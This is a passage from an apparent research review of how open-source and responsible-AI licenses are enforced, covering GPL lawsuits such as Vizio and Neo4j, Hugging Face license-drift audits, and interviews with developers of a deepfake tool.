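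In the United States, the first comparable suits concerned BusyBox, a set of small utilities that manufacturers build into routers and televisions. Two of its developers, Erik Andersen and Rob Landley, sued Monsoon Multimedia in September 2007 for withholding source code. Monsoon settled about six weeks later, agreeing to publish the code, appoint a compliance officer, tell earlier customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Verizon, which distributed routers containing BusyBox, settled a similar suit within about three months.

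In December 2009 Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit that defends free software, sued fourteen companies, including Best Buy and Samsung. Another defendant, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, stopped defending itself while its assets were going to creditors. In mid-2010 a federal judge in New York awarded $90,000 in damages for willful infringement and about $48,000 in legal costs. The judge also ordered Westinghouse to stop distributing BusyBox and to hand over its remaining televisions containing it. Because Westinghouse had given up, the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would end.

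The developers of Stockfish, a chess program licensed under version 3 of the GPL, sued the German company ChessBase in July 2021. ChessBase was selling Fat Fritz 2, which combined Stockfish's code with a neural network the company had trained, and another program that the developers identified as a copy of Stockfish. They accused ChessBase of hiding the code's origin and withholding source code, and declared the company's license terminated. The parties settled in November 2022. ChessBase agreed to stop selling both programs, not to distribute anything containing Stockfish for a year, and to appoint a compliance officer. The developers did not announce any payment.

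Christoph Hellwig, who writes code for Linux, had less success when he sued VMware in Hamburg in March 2015 with funding from the Software Freedom Conservancy. VMware's software runs many virtual computers on one machine. Hellwig argued that the company had combined Linux code with its own core program so closely that the GPL required it to publish both. The courts never decided that question. The trial court dismissed the suit in July 2016 because Hellwig had not shown precisely which protected passages in VMware's product were his, and an appeals court agreed in February 2019. VMware then said it would remove the disputed Linux component from future versions.

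Linux has thousands of authors, so a single contributor may find it hard to prove ownership of any particular part. AI developers could have a similar problem with merged models. If someone averages the weights of five models, the publisher of one would have to show both that weights can be copyrighted and what the new file took from its own release.

### Vendors who sell a way out of the GPL

Some companies offer the same program under two licenses. Customers can use it for free under the GPL and publish the source code of what they build on it, or pay for a commercial license and keep their code private. If a customer does neither, the vendor has lost a sale and can calculate the loss.

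Artifex offers Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, under either the GPL or a paid commercial license. The South Korean company Hancom built Ghostscript into its office software without paying or releasing its source code, and Artifex sued in California in December 2016. Hancom argued that it had never signed a contract. In April 2017 the judge let both the contract and copyright claims proceed, finding it plausible that Hancom had accepted the GPL by using the software under it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that copyright law overrode the contract claim, because the GPL required Hancom to publish source code and copyright law does not. A later ruling let Artifex argue that the price of a commercial license could measure its loss. The parties settled confidentially about a year after the suit began.

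Entr'Ouvert, a French cooperative, sued the telecommunications company Orange in 2011 over Lasso, a program that lets people use one login for several websites. Orange had used Lasso in a system for a French government portal without following the GPL. The French courts had to decide whether breaking an open license is copyright infringement or only breach of contract, a question much like the one in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Two courts rejected the infringement claim before France's highest civil court revived it in October 2022. In February 2024, nearly thirteen years after the suit began, the Paris Court of Appeal found for Entr'Ouvert and awarded it damages that included €500,000 for lost income and €150,000 for moral harm.

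A university group that gives its model away under a RAIL license has no price list, so it could not calculate damages as Artifex and Entr'Ouvert did.

### Whether a buyer can sue

The Software Freedom Conservancy is suing the television maker Vizio as a customer, whereas programmers and vendors usually sue as copyright owners. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, found Linux and other GPL software inside, and asked for the source code. According to the law firm Proskauer, the private exchanges began in August 2018. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply the code. The Conservancy sued in a California state court in October 2021. According to its *Current Status of Vizio Case*, it demanded only the complete source code and no money.

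The Conservancy's main argument is that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers, and that buyers may enforce it as third-party beneficiaries because it exists partly for their benefit. Mitchell (2023), in *We Were Wrong About the GPLs*, points out that to make this argument, the Conservancy's lawyers had to tell the court that the Conservancy's own published guidance and the Free Software Foundation's answers to common questions were legally wrong. Vizio's televisions also had a menu that offered source code on request, and the Conservancy's second argument, which does not depend on the license, is that an employee accepted this offer through customer support.

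Vizio tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law overrode the contract claim. A federal judge sent it back because the demand for source code included an "extra element" beyond copyright, and in December 2023 the state judge also refused to end the case before trial. The publisher of a RAIL model could use these rulings and *Artifex* to argue against preemption, on the basis that a flow-down clause requires distributors to bind the next recipient as well as limiting how they copy. No court has tested that argument, and a judge might still see the clause as control over redistribution.

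Two rulings in the winter of 2025–26 narrowed the Vizio dispute but did not settle it. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports that on December 4, 2025, the judge issued a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code. Judges issue tentative rulings only to show the lawyers which way they are leaning before a hearing. In February 2026 the judge left the question to a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that the parties still disputed what the license was meant to do, and who had asked Vizio for the code and when.

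In the other ruling, on December 23, the judge found that version 2 of the GPL does not require Vizio to let owners reinstall modified software or to keep the television working afterward. Version 3 does require manufacturers to provide installation information, but it did not apply here. The Software Freedom Conservancy responded that it had never asked for a guarantee that modified televisions would work, and that it would keep pressing for the installation scripts. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, celebrated the decision (Corbet, 2026, *GPLv2 and installation requirements*). If other courts agree, a company can comply with version 2 by publishing its code and still use a hardware lock to stop people from running modified versions.

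The trial has been delayed repeatedly. It was due to start on January 12, 2026, but four days earlier, about an hour before a preliminary hearing, the judge postponed the hearing and effectively took the trial off the calendar (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). The court later chose August 10 as the new trial date. In early December 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing with a trial in "late 2026", but it had last updated that entry in February. Its home page showed no news of a verdict or settlement.

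Even a win for the Conservancy would give limited help to someone harmed by a forbidden use of AI. A television buyer receives a copy of the software, and the GPL requires distributors to offer source code to people who receive copies. A harassment victim usually receives no copy of the model, so the victim would have to persuade a court that the license was written to protect outsiders. OpenRAIL-M is unclear on that point.

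### Neo4j and the fork that removed a restriction

*Neo4j v. PureThink* is the most direct test of whether a restriction survives a fork, because the defendants deleted one and argued that the license allowed it. Neo4j makes a graph database, which stores information as a network of linked items. It used to let users choose between a paid license and the AGPL for its Enterprise Edition. The AGPL is a version of the GPL that also requires people to share their source code if they modify the software and let others use it over a network. In May 2018, with version 3.4, Neo4j kept the text of the AGPL but attached the Commons Clause, which barred people who had not paid from reselling the software or selling certain support services. From version 3.5, released that November, Neo4j offered the Enterprise Edition only under a commercial license.

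John Mark Suhy ran PureThink, a consulting company that partnered with Neo4j. After the partnership ended, Suhy and a nonprofit called the Graph Foundation promoted ONgDB, a fork that included Neo4j's newer code under the AGPL without the Commons Clause. They advertised it as a free and open-source version of Neo4j's Enterprise Edition. In November 2018 Neo4j sued in federal court in California, at first mainly over its trademark and the advertising.

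The case between Neo4j and Suhy depended on one sentence in section 7 of the AGPL. Under that sentence, if a program's notice places it under the AGPL along with "a term that is a further restriction, you may remove that term." Suhy's side took this to cover any restriction beyond the AGPL, including one added by the program's owner. Neo4j read it as covering only restrictions added by someone who received the program and passed it on.

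In May 2021 the trial court sided with Neo4j. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes the court's reasoning that the AGPL defines "you" as the person receiving the license, so its ban on further restrictions binds recipients and not the owner. The court added that an owner has the exclusive right to license its work on terms of its choosing, and that reading the AGPL otherwise would go against principles of contract and copyright law. The court also issued a preliminary injunction against the defendants' use of the Neo4j trademark and some of their claims about ONgDB. The Graph Foundation had already settled and agreed to stop distributing the disputed versions.

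The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in February 2022. The court called it "literally false" to describe ONgDB as a free and open-source version of the Enterprise Edition, because section 7 let people remove only restrictions that an earlier licensee had added. But the court marked the decision as not for publication and, with narrow exceptions, not precedent (Mitchell, 2022).

The history of the clause supports Suhy's reading. *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (Kühn, 2026) describes a common trick from around 2000, in which a company put the GPL in its source code and added a note forbidding commercial use. Version 2 of the GPL stopped later distributors from adding restrictions but did not address original authors who published contradictory terms. According to Kühn, the drafters of version 3 wrote the removal clause, which the AGPL shares, to solve that problem. On the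 court's reading, the clause does not cover the case it was written for. Kühn took some part in the drafting and testified as an expert for the defense, and so is not a neutral observer.

Neo4j argued more simply that it owned the code and had plainly prohibited resale, so a reader could hardly think it meant to permit it. The Software Freedom Conservancy answered in a later brief that Neo4j had chosen to adopt the entire AGPL, including the removal clause, and that the court should not save the company from its own poor drafting. Neo4j could have written a new license without the clause. Neo4j's intention and the clause it had copied were both clear, but the court gave more weight to an owner's power over its own work.

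After a trial in late 2023, the court ordered Suhy and the companies in 2024 to pay about $597,000, plus interest. Part of the case against them rested on a section of the DMCA that forbids removing copyright information from a work. That section is separate from the DMCA's rules on technical locks and could matter to anyone who replaces a license file in a copied project. Suhy appealed, and the Software Freedom Conservancy filed its brief in January 2025. The Free Software Foundation (2025) announced its own in March, saying Neo4j had made baseless assertions about the foundation and the AGPL.

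The appeals court never ruled on the final judgment. Kühn reported in April 2026 that the case had ended in a voluntary dismissal. The trial court's reading of section 7 therefore binds these parties but no other judge. The only appellate discussion of that reading is in the short 2022 decision.

Neo4j won in court only after pursuing the case for more than five years against identifiable defendants with business records and customers. By then, ONgDB had been available for years. Versions that Neo4j had released under the plain AGPL before May 2018 remained legal to fork. RAIL licenses have no removal clause, so someone who strips their restrictions could not use Suhy's main defense. Contractor and colleagues warned that version 3 of the GPL forbids adding use restrictions to code it covers. Under the *Neo4j* ruling, an original author could add them anyway and expect a court to enforce them.

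The false-advertising ruling gives owners another way to attack a fork. In *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the ruling as support for the accepted meaning of "open source". Mitchell objects that neither court mentioned the initiative or its list of approved licenses. On a narrower reading, the defendants misled customers by telling them they could have Neo4j's product without its restriction. A company that sells AI models might bring a similar claim against a competitor that relabels one of them as Apache 2.0. A research group that sells nothing would struggle to bring one, because the federal false-advertising law protects commercial interests.

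The argument about section 7 reopened in 2026 after two German companies, Nextcloud and IONOS, launched Euro-Office, a fork of the office software OnlyOffice. OnlyOffice's license adds two terms to the AGPL: distributors must keep its logo, and they get no right to use its trademarks. Kühn calls this contradictory, since nobody could lawfully display the logo or remove it. Westerik (2026), in a legal opinion on the dispute, treats the combination as an unresolved question, because the AGPL expressly permits some additions of both kinds. OnlyOffice posted a formal notice accusing Euro-Office of breaching the license and suspended its partnership with Nextcloud. Its chief executive offered to accept the Free Software Foundation's view, according to devtake's *The FSF just told OnlyOffice it can't use AGPLv3 to block forks*, and the foundation then said that users could delete the logo requirement.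 As of April 2026 the parties had not gone to court.

### Which terms owners enforced

| Case | Who sued | Term in dispute | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welte v. Sitecom | Programmer | Source code and license text | Injunction | Weeks |
| BusyBox developers v. Monsoon | Programmers | Source code | Settlement with payment | About six weeks |
| BusyBox plaintiffs v. Westinghouse | Programmer and nonprofit | Source code | $90,000, costs and an injunction | Under a year |
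| Hellwig v. VMware | Programmer | Source code | Dismissed | Four years |
| Artifex v. Hancom | Vendor | Source code or payment | Confidential settlement | About a year |
| Entr'Ouvert v. Orange | Vendor | GPL terms or payment | At least €650,000 | Nearly thirteen years |
| Stockfish v. ChessBase | Programmers | Source code and notices | Settlement; one-year ban on distribution | Sixteen months |
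| Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio | Buyer | Source code | No verdict announced | Over five years |
| Neo4j v. PureThink | Vendor | Limit on commercial use | Injunction and about $597,000 | Over five years |

Nearly all these owners wanted source code, notices or money. Every defendant was a company or the head of one, with a product or service that the owner could examine, which made a breach comparatively easy to prove. Welte, for example, could buy a router, find his code in it and show that the box contained no license. A defendant could also end the dispute easily by publishing some files, which helps explain why Monsoon settled so quickly.

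Hellwig sued VMware, a large company with a valuable product, but lost because he did not prove his own contribution. Courts did sometimes enforce limits on use. The Commons Clause restricted what people could do with Neo4j's software, and the company recovered a substantial sum from a small consultancy. But Neo4j was protecting its sales, so it had a financial reason to pay lawyers for years and could measure part of its loss in license fees.

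No court appears to have enforced a purely ethical use restriction in a software license in a reported judgment, so a developer who threatens to sue over a harmful use has no earlier victory to cite. Such restrictions have long been available to programmers. The JSON license bans using the software for evil, and the Hippocratic License of 2019 forbids uses that violate human rights. These terms may still be valid, because courts can rule on them only if someone brings a claim.

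Truth Social shows that an ordinary copyleft license gives developers little control over how their software is used. In 2021 Donald Trump's media company built the social network on Mastodon, a program licensed under the AGPL, and at first offered no source code. Mastodon's founder demanded the code, and the Software Freedom Conservancy publicly accused the company of breaking the license. The company posted the code within weeks. Many Mastodon users strongly disliked the site, but the AGPL gave the developers no power to close it or control what people posted there.

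### Settlements, caution and unseen breaches

Court records leave out most enforcement. By mid-2006 Welte's project had closed about a hundred cases, the great majority without a judgment. The Software Freedom Conservancy's compliance director says in *The story of the Vizio lawsuit* that the organization often receives reports of violations by email, and the Vizio case began with such reports. According to Proskauer, the Conservancy tried to settle with Vizio privately before suing, as it usually does. A company that corrects its product after a polite letter may leave no public record of the dispute.

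Some private settlements were more about money than compliance. Patrick McHardy, another netfilter programmer, approached dozens of companies in Germany over GPL breaches. He typically asked a company to sign a promise to comply, with a penalty for any later breach, then collected the penalty when he found another. Other netfilter developers objected and took him to court. Under a 2022 settlement, he needs the agreement of a majority of the project's core team to enforce the license over netfilter code. Published judgments therefore understate how much companies have paid over the GPL, and they contain little evidence of whether those payments gave users any source code.

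Companies may also comply because they fear a lawsuit, even if no one ever sues, and law firms encourage this. Writing about the December ruling for Vizio, DLA Piper (2026) urged organizations to understand their open-source licenses so that they don't accidentally become obliged to disclose their own code. Baker Botts advised companies to keep track of the open-source software they use. This fits Contractor and colleagues' prediction that licenses would influence companies through their lawyers, but it doesn't show how many clients follow the advice. The advice also concerns source code, for which lawyers can point to judgments and settlements.

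Court records omit breaches that nobody notices. Welte and the BusyBox developers could detect their code in products on sale, but an abusive message may contain nothing that identifies the model that produced it. The small number of lawsuits over harmful uses could therefore reflect widespread compliance, undetected violations or a reluctance to sue, and we cannot determine which from court records alone.

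## Audits of whether license terms survive copying

Researchers can read the license labels that publishers post publicly on model hubs, which lets them examine far more copies than the courts have. Some teams have counted how many models come with use restrictions. Others have looked for license drift, the loss or loosening of license terms as material passes from one project to the next.

### How many models come with use restrictions

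Hugging Face displays a license label for every model whose publisher entered one. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found RAIL licenses on 41,700 of 174,163 licensed models, or 24.0%, up from 1% in September 2022, just after the release of Stable Diffusion, and 10% in January 2023. When they counted again in 2025, RAIL licenses covered 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models. Open-source licenses, in which they included MIT, Apache, BSD and the GPL family, covered 61.5%.

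The number of RAIL models still nearly doubled, since a 12.1% share comes to about 79,000 models, but the number of models under open-source licenses roughly quadrupled in the same period. The 2025 paper can therefore describe adoption as increasing, even though a licensed model was only half as likely as before to have a RAIL license.

The two shares are not strictly comparable. The 2024 count listed Llama 2 separately, although its license also restricts use. Adding the 3,566 Llama 2 models raises the earlier share to 26.0%. In the 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues treated all licenses with use restrictions as RAIL licenses, but they did not list the labels they counted. If they included Llama and Gemma, a like-for-like comparison would show a steeper fall than the published figures show.

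A different team got a figure seven percentage points higher at almost the same time, probably because the two teams included different licenses. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, sorted the labels on 605,367 licensed models in April 2025 and put 19.0% of them in a category for AI-specific licenses, which often restrict use. They could not classify another 13.5% of the labels, some of which may stand for custom licenses with their own restrictions.

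All these percentages exclude models with no license label, which make up most of Hugging Face. About 62% of the 1.7 million models in McDuff and colleagues' 2025 data had no label, and *open source ai discovery* reports an "unknown" license for 58% of its sample. RAIL models made up less than 5% of all models on Hugging Face in 2025.

Counting models also gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as Stable Diffusion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) instead weights models by downloads, using Hugging Face's internal logs and counting each user at most once a day per model. Its figures on model attributes come from 2,875 heavily downloaded models that account for about half of all downloads. Models with an acceptable-use policy (a list of forbidden uses) received 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025. In 2025, models under open-use licenses received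 55.1%, and those with no documented license 31.2%. The yearly figures do not support the claim, made in one of the paper's captions, that acceptable-use policies are mainly replacing open-use licenses.

Longpre and colleagues also recorded whether users had to accept conditions before downloading a model, which affects whether a contract exists. Models that required this received about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Even if all of them had acceptable-use policies, most downloads of models with such policies involved no click on the hub that a court could treat as agreement.

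Many models may carry a RAIL license only because their developers built on a model that already had one. RAIL licenses were most common on text-to-image models, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Because the flow-down clause passes restrictions on to derivatives, one base model's license can account for thousands of RAIL labels. When developers build on a permissively licensed model instead, the RAIL share falls without anyone breaking a license. This has probably happened with Alibaba's Qwen, which had more than 150,000 derivative models by August 2026, according to TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face report.

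### Developers who moved to permissive licenses

Some developers of popular models have also dropped use restrictions from their own releases. DeepSeek attached restrictions to its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it released R1, the reasoning model that made the company widely known, under the permissive MIT license. Google dropped its use restrictions with Gemma 4 in 2026.

In May 2026, Nvidia announced that future releases in four model families, including its Nemotron language models, would use OpenMDW, a permissive license written to cover all the parts of an AI release. OpenMDW (2026), the Linux Foundation project behind the license, reviewed public releases that summer and found that 12 publishers had released 48 groups of models under it. That is a small number for a hub with millions of models, but Nvidia's models are likely to have many derivatives.

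Chinese developers have shifted licensing further toward permissive terms. TMTPost reports that more than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licenses that allow modification and commercial use. These licenses could still restrict how the models are used, as OpenRAIL-M does while allowing both.

The trend has exceptions. Stable Diffusion went from a use-restricted license to an open-source one and then back, according to McDuff and colleagues. They suggest that developers hesitate to adopt use restrictions because the restrictions lack standard wording and courts have not tested them. The EU's exemption for open-source models gives developers another reason to choose permissive terms.

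A use restriction can also limit the developer that wrote it. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a collection of training text, under a license with use restrictions, and later switched it to an open data license. According to McDuff and colleagues, the switch enabled the institute to release its OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

License changes between model versions complicate any search for license drift. A programmer who fine-tunes Gemma 4 and labels the result Apache 2.0 is following Google's terms. The same label on a derivative of Gemma 3 leaves out restrictions that Google requires people to pass on. An auditor therefore has to know which version of a model someone started from, as well as its family.

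### License changes between parent and derivative models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of license drift between models. It draws on the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where publishers can record which model they started from. The study used these entries to build family trees, then compared license labels across 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its direct derivative. The labels differed in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000.

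They next asked whether the changes ran in a consistent direction. For each pair of licenses, they noted which direction of change was more common. For example, more derivatives went from the Gemma terms to Apache 2.0 than the reverse. They then looked for the ranking of the twenty most common licenses that matched the most of these directions. The best ranking matched 132 of 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes. If people had changed licenses at random, no ranking would have matched much more than half.

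The Gemma terms come first in that ranking, so derivatives tended to move away from them. Seven of the first eight licenses are Gemma, Llama or RAIL licenses, and the other forbids commercial use. Laufer and colleagues conclude that licenses drift from restrictive and commercial terms toward permissive and copyleft ones. They suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

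The ranking does not fully fit that conclusion. BLOOM's RAIL license and the Llama 3.3 license come after MIT, and the general "openrail" label comes after Apache 2.0. Some developers may have added use restrictions to derivatives of permissively licensed models, which Apache 2.0 allows. Others may have picked a label from Hugging Face's list without much thought.

Carelessness could also explain some of the drift toward permissive licenses. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards containing words such as "automatically generated". Someone who lets a training tool write the documentation may never look at the parent's license, and so might drop a use restriction without having any view on openness or lawsuits.

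The 14.98% figure also does not measure violations. It covers every kind of license, including the permissive ones that dominate the hub, and a change from MIT to Apache 2.0 removes no use restriction. A company may also have replaced OpenRAIL-M with its own contract, which the license allows if the prohibitions stay. The large majority of pairs had matching labels, but in many of these both models had permissive licenses, so there was no use restriction to lose. Measuring how often use restrictions disappear would require a separate rate for models derived from RAIL, Llama and Gemma parents, which the overall figure does not provide.

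The overall rate can still illustrate how small losses add up. If 15% of derivatives change the license label at each step, about 61% still have the original label after three steps (0.85³), and about 20% after ten.

This calculation assumes that the rate is the same for every license and at every step, that developers choose independently, and that nobody restores a changed label. Laufer and colleagues' results conflict with the first assumption, because developers of derivative models changed some licenses much more often than others. If the rate for a restrictive license were 30%, for instance, only about 34% of third-generation models would keep its label.

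One developer's licensing choice can also affect later developers. If a developer near the top of a model's family tree removes a restriction, everyone who builds on that version starts without it. Developers who repackage other people's models are especially influential. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups, which convert models to run more efficiently or in particular programs, together received over 22% of downloads of recent models. A labeling mistake by one of these groups could reach more users than thousands of mistakes by hobbyists.

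Long chains are also less common than the example might suggest. A few models on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations removed from their original ancestor, but most family trees are broad and shallow. Many derivatives are made directly from one base model, so for most of them the first step from the base model matters most.

Laufer and colleagues could study only the relationships that publishers recorded. Someone who deliberately removes a restriction has a reason to hide where the model came from, so the data probably omit some of the clearest violations.

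### From models to applications

In a 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues followed licenses one stage further, from models into the programs that use them. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for Python files that mentioned any of the 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes. A mention could be a stray comment, so they checked the structure of each file for commands that load a model. This left 136,375 code repositories that used 6,999 models. They scanned the repositories for license texts and compared what they found with the models' labels.

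One audit classified 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%) as license violations. In 84.9% of these violations, the model had an AI-specific license and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications using a model with an AI-specific license also had a license of that kind.

The rate depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licenses are compatible. Jewitt and colleagues added rules for AI licenses to an established table of software licenses. One added rule requires an application to include the model's license terms, even if the application's own code is under another license. They also scored the same links with two older sets of rules, from the European Commission's Licensing Assistant and from PeaTMOSS, an earlier study of how programmers reuse models.

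| Stage | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | European Commission's rules | PeaTMOSS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Almost all of the difference at the model-to-application stage comes from the treatment of AI licenses. Excluding cases where a model with an AI-specific license feeds a permissively licensed application reduces the 35.5% to 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues call the step from model to application the critical point of failure, but under the European Commission's rules it is the stage with the fewest violations. The older rules miss real obligations because they were designed for ordinary software and don't cover bans on particular uses, but that doesn't make every link the new rules flag a violation.

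Suppose a student writes a program that draws birthday cards with Stable Diffusion and publishes it on GitHub under the MIT license. The repository contains the student's code and the name of the model. When someone runs the program, it downloads the weights from Hugging Face, which displays the original license. The student has not distributed the model, and the MIT license covers only the student's own code, so the flow-down clause probably does not apply. Jewitt and colleagues' rules would still flag the link unless the repository included the model's license.

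The answer changes if the student includes the weights in the repository or runs the program as a public website. OpenRAIL-M counts an online service as distribution, so the student would have to bind the site's users to the restrictions. A scan of source code cannot reliably show whether anyone runs the code as a service. If most of these applications only load a model, the true rate of violations is below 35.5%, but nobody has measured how many do.

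The 0.4% figure has a similar weakness. Programmers rarely put an AI-specific license on application code, whatever model they use. Such licenses made up only 0.2% of the licenses Jewitt and colleagues found in the repositories. A permissive license on an application mostly reflects how programmers usually license code. Jewitt and colleagues also found permissive licenses on 81.5% of repositories that call proprietary services, and those programs contain no part of the provider's model.

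The scan found AI license terms in almost none of the applications. A programmer who downloads one of these programs will usually find no list of forbidden uses in the repository, whether or not the law required one. Copyleft terms survived more often, with 25.3% of applications keeping the license type of a copyleft model. But programmers know copyleft licenses from ordinary software, and some would have chosen one for their own code anyway.

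Most of the conflicts would be easy to fix. For 86.4% of them, Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a license for the application that was compatible with everything the application used. The researchers attribute the conflicts to convenience, limited knowledge of licensing and perhaps the default settings of hosting sites. If they are right, a warning at publication might preserve more license terms than the threat of a lawsuit.

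### Missing license texts

A label gives only the name of a license, but the flow-down clause depends on the text. A recipient who sees only the word "openrail" has not seen the thirteen forbidden uses. This general label also does not identify which RAIL license applies, and RAIL licenses differ in the uses they forbid.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether publishers include the license text at all. They studied only models, datasets and applications labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These licenses have no use restrictions but require people to keep the license text and copyright notice, which is among the easiest license duties to meet because a developer only has to copy a file.

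Of 4,077 models with one of these labels, 95.8% lacked the full license text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a notice naming the copyright holder, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Large organizations did no better than hobbyists, as only seven of 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face met both requirements. One widely used text model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 label but not the license text, so developers of the 907 applications in the sample that depend on it did not receive a copy with the model to pass on.

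The design of the two sites probably explains much of the gap. Programmers on GitHub usually put a file named LICENSE in the main folder, while publishers on Hugging Face usually enter the license as a line at the top of the model card. In this sample, 93.4% of models had no license file, compared with 39.8% of applications.

Jewitt and colleagues then took the few models that had both the license text and a notice, and searched for the notice in applications that used them. It appeared in 121 of 2,104 links between a model and an application, or 5.75%. Notices from datasets survived more often, appearing in 16 of 58 links between a dataset that had both and a model trained on it, but that sample is too small to support a precise rate.

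The search ignored punctuation and capitalization but otherwise required an exact match, so it missed notices that developers had reworded. It also has the same problem as the 2025 audit, because an application that only loads a model may have no duty to reproduce its notice. The 95.8% figure is more reliable because it concerns files that publishers should have supplied with their own models. The team looked only in files with likely names, but in a comparison with full scans of 364 model repositories, this method completely missed the licenses in only 2.2%.

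The sample is not typical of Hugging Face as a whole. It includes only models that have a documented training dataset and are used by at least one application on GitHub, and only 7.1% of all models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Publishers who document their data may be more careful about licenses than others, so license problems may be more common outside the sample.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the license text, reuse may fall outside the license and expose users to infringement claims. This legal conclusion is less certain than the paper's count, because a publisher who labeled its own model Apache 2.0 would struggle to sue someone for relying on that label. The missing text matters more for a RAIL license. A user can guess roughly what "MIT" permits, but may not know that a RAIL license forbids certain uses without seeing the list.

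This audit also took each label as given. A Llama derivative relabeled as MIT, with a complete MIT license attached, would have passed the check for license text. Laufer and colleagues would have recorded a change of license, but only if the publisher had named the parent model. The 95.8% and the 14.98% therefore measure different failures, and we cannot combine them into one rate of lost restrictions.

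### What people do with the models

These researchers all worked from public records, so they could not examine models that companies modify and keep on their own servers, or copies that people share privately. A harasser, for example, has a strong reason to keep a modified model off Hugging Face.

Even for public models, a license label doesn't show how people use the model. Suppose one developer fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to produce fake nude pictures of real people and keeps the RAIL label, while another fine-tunes it to make birthday cards and relabels it MIT. An audit of labels would count the first model as a success and the second as a failure, even though only the first developer's users are likely to do what the license forbids.

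McDuff and colleagues point to techniques that might one day help show what effects a license has. A developer could hide a fingerprint in a model to identify later copies, or watermark its outputs to show which model produced a harmful picture. People could also report suspected breaches on a public site, as programmers already do with questions about open-source licenses. Someone would still have to find the picture and establish that the person who made it had broken the license terms, which none of the audits attempted for any model.

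## What developers say and whether people read the terms

A license label doesn't show why a developer chose the license or whether anyone who downloaded the model read it. To find out, researchers have interviewed developers and lawyers, recorded which pages software shoppers open, and tested whether people notice absurd terms.

### Contributors to a deepfake tool

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos in which software has put one person's face on another's body. The researchers wanted to learn how the participants reasoned about the ethics of their work. The participants included programmers, testers, moderators and users, both hobbyist and professional. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years'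 programming experience and two years' experience with AI. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

The researchers chose the project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics. The project publicly opposed making pornography of people without their consent. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography of this kind.

The leaders thought they were powerless because they had released the program under the GPL, which lets anyone run it for any purpose. Switching to a more restrictive license would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But Widder and colleagues point out that a leader who complained about this lack of control had helped choose the GPL. Nobody in the project seriously considered an alternative. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project", partly because it would lose free help.

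The leaders also discussed building in a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify the results as deepfakes, but decided against both. Many participants saw no point in adding code that anyone could delete, and some felt that forcing restrictions on users would amount to invading their computers.

One leader argued that a filter would make things worse. Someone would fork the program to remove the filter, and users would move to the fork, leaving behind the original project's ethical guidelines and moderators. Another participant recalled that when GitHub took down a tool popular with music pirates, copies spread widely.

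The prediction about forks is plausible, but the project never tested it by releasing a version with a filter. One participant disagreed with the leaders. He thought a filter would stop many people who want to make pornography, because they mostly care about the finished video, not how the software works, and only very good programmers could remove the filter. But its effect would depend on how many people switched to an unfiltered fork, which can't be learned from interviews. Widder and colleagues recommend that researchers study how durable and effective such restrictions are.

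The leaders tried to influence the people around the software instead of restricting the software itself. They posted a statement on the project's GitHub page listing uses they would not support, and they banned even discussing pornographic content in their chat server and forum. They refused technical help to people who wanted to make such content, and sometimes banned them. Making a convincing deepfake took skill and a lot of manual setup, so losing access to help was a real setback, and copying the code into a fork would not replace the volunteers who answered questions.

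This approach had clear limits. One leader acknowledged that people with forbidden purposes would not mention them. Another sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography, but he ignored this because the reports helped him fix the software. The leaders were also trying to make the program easier to use and its results more realistic. If they succeeded, fewer people would need their help, so refusing it would deter fewer people.

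The project's leaders also responded to pressure from the companies whose services they used. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and the chat service Discord had banned some members. One leader said the project had issued its public statements in response. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page. The companies therefore obtained changes that the GPL did not require. But they seem to have acted unevenly, since the leaders complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornography site without facing the same restrictions.

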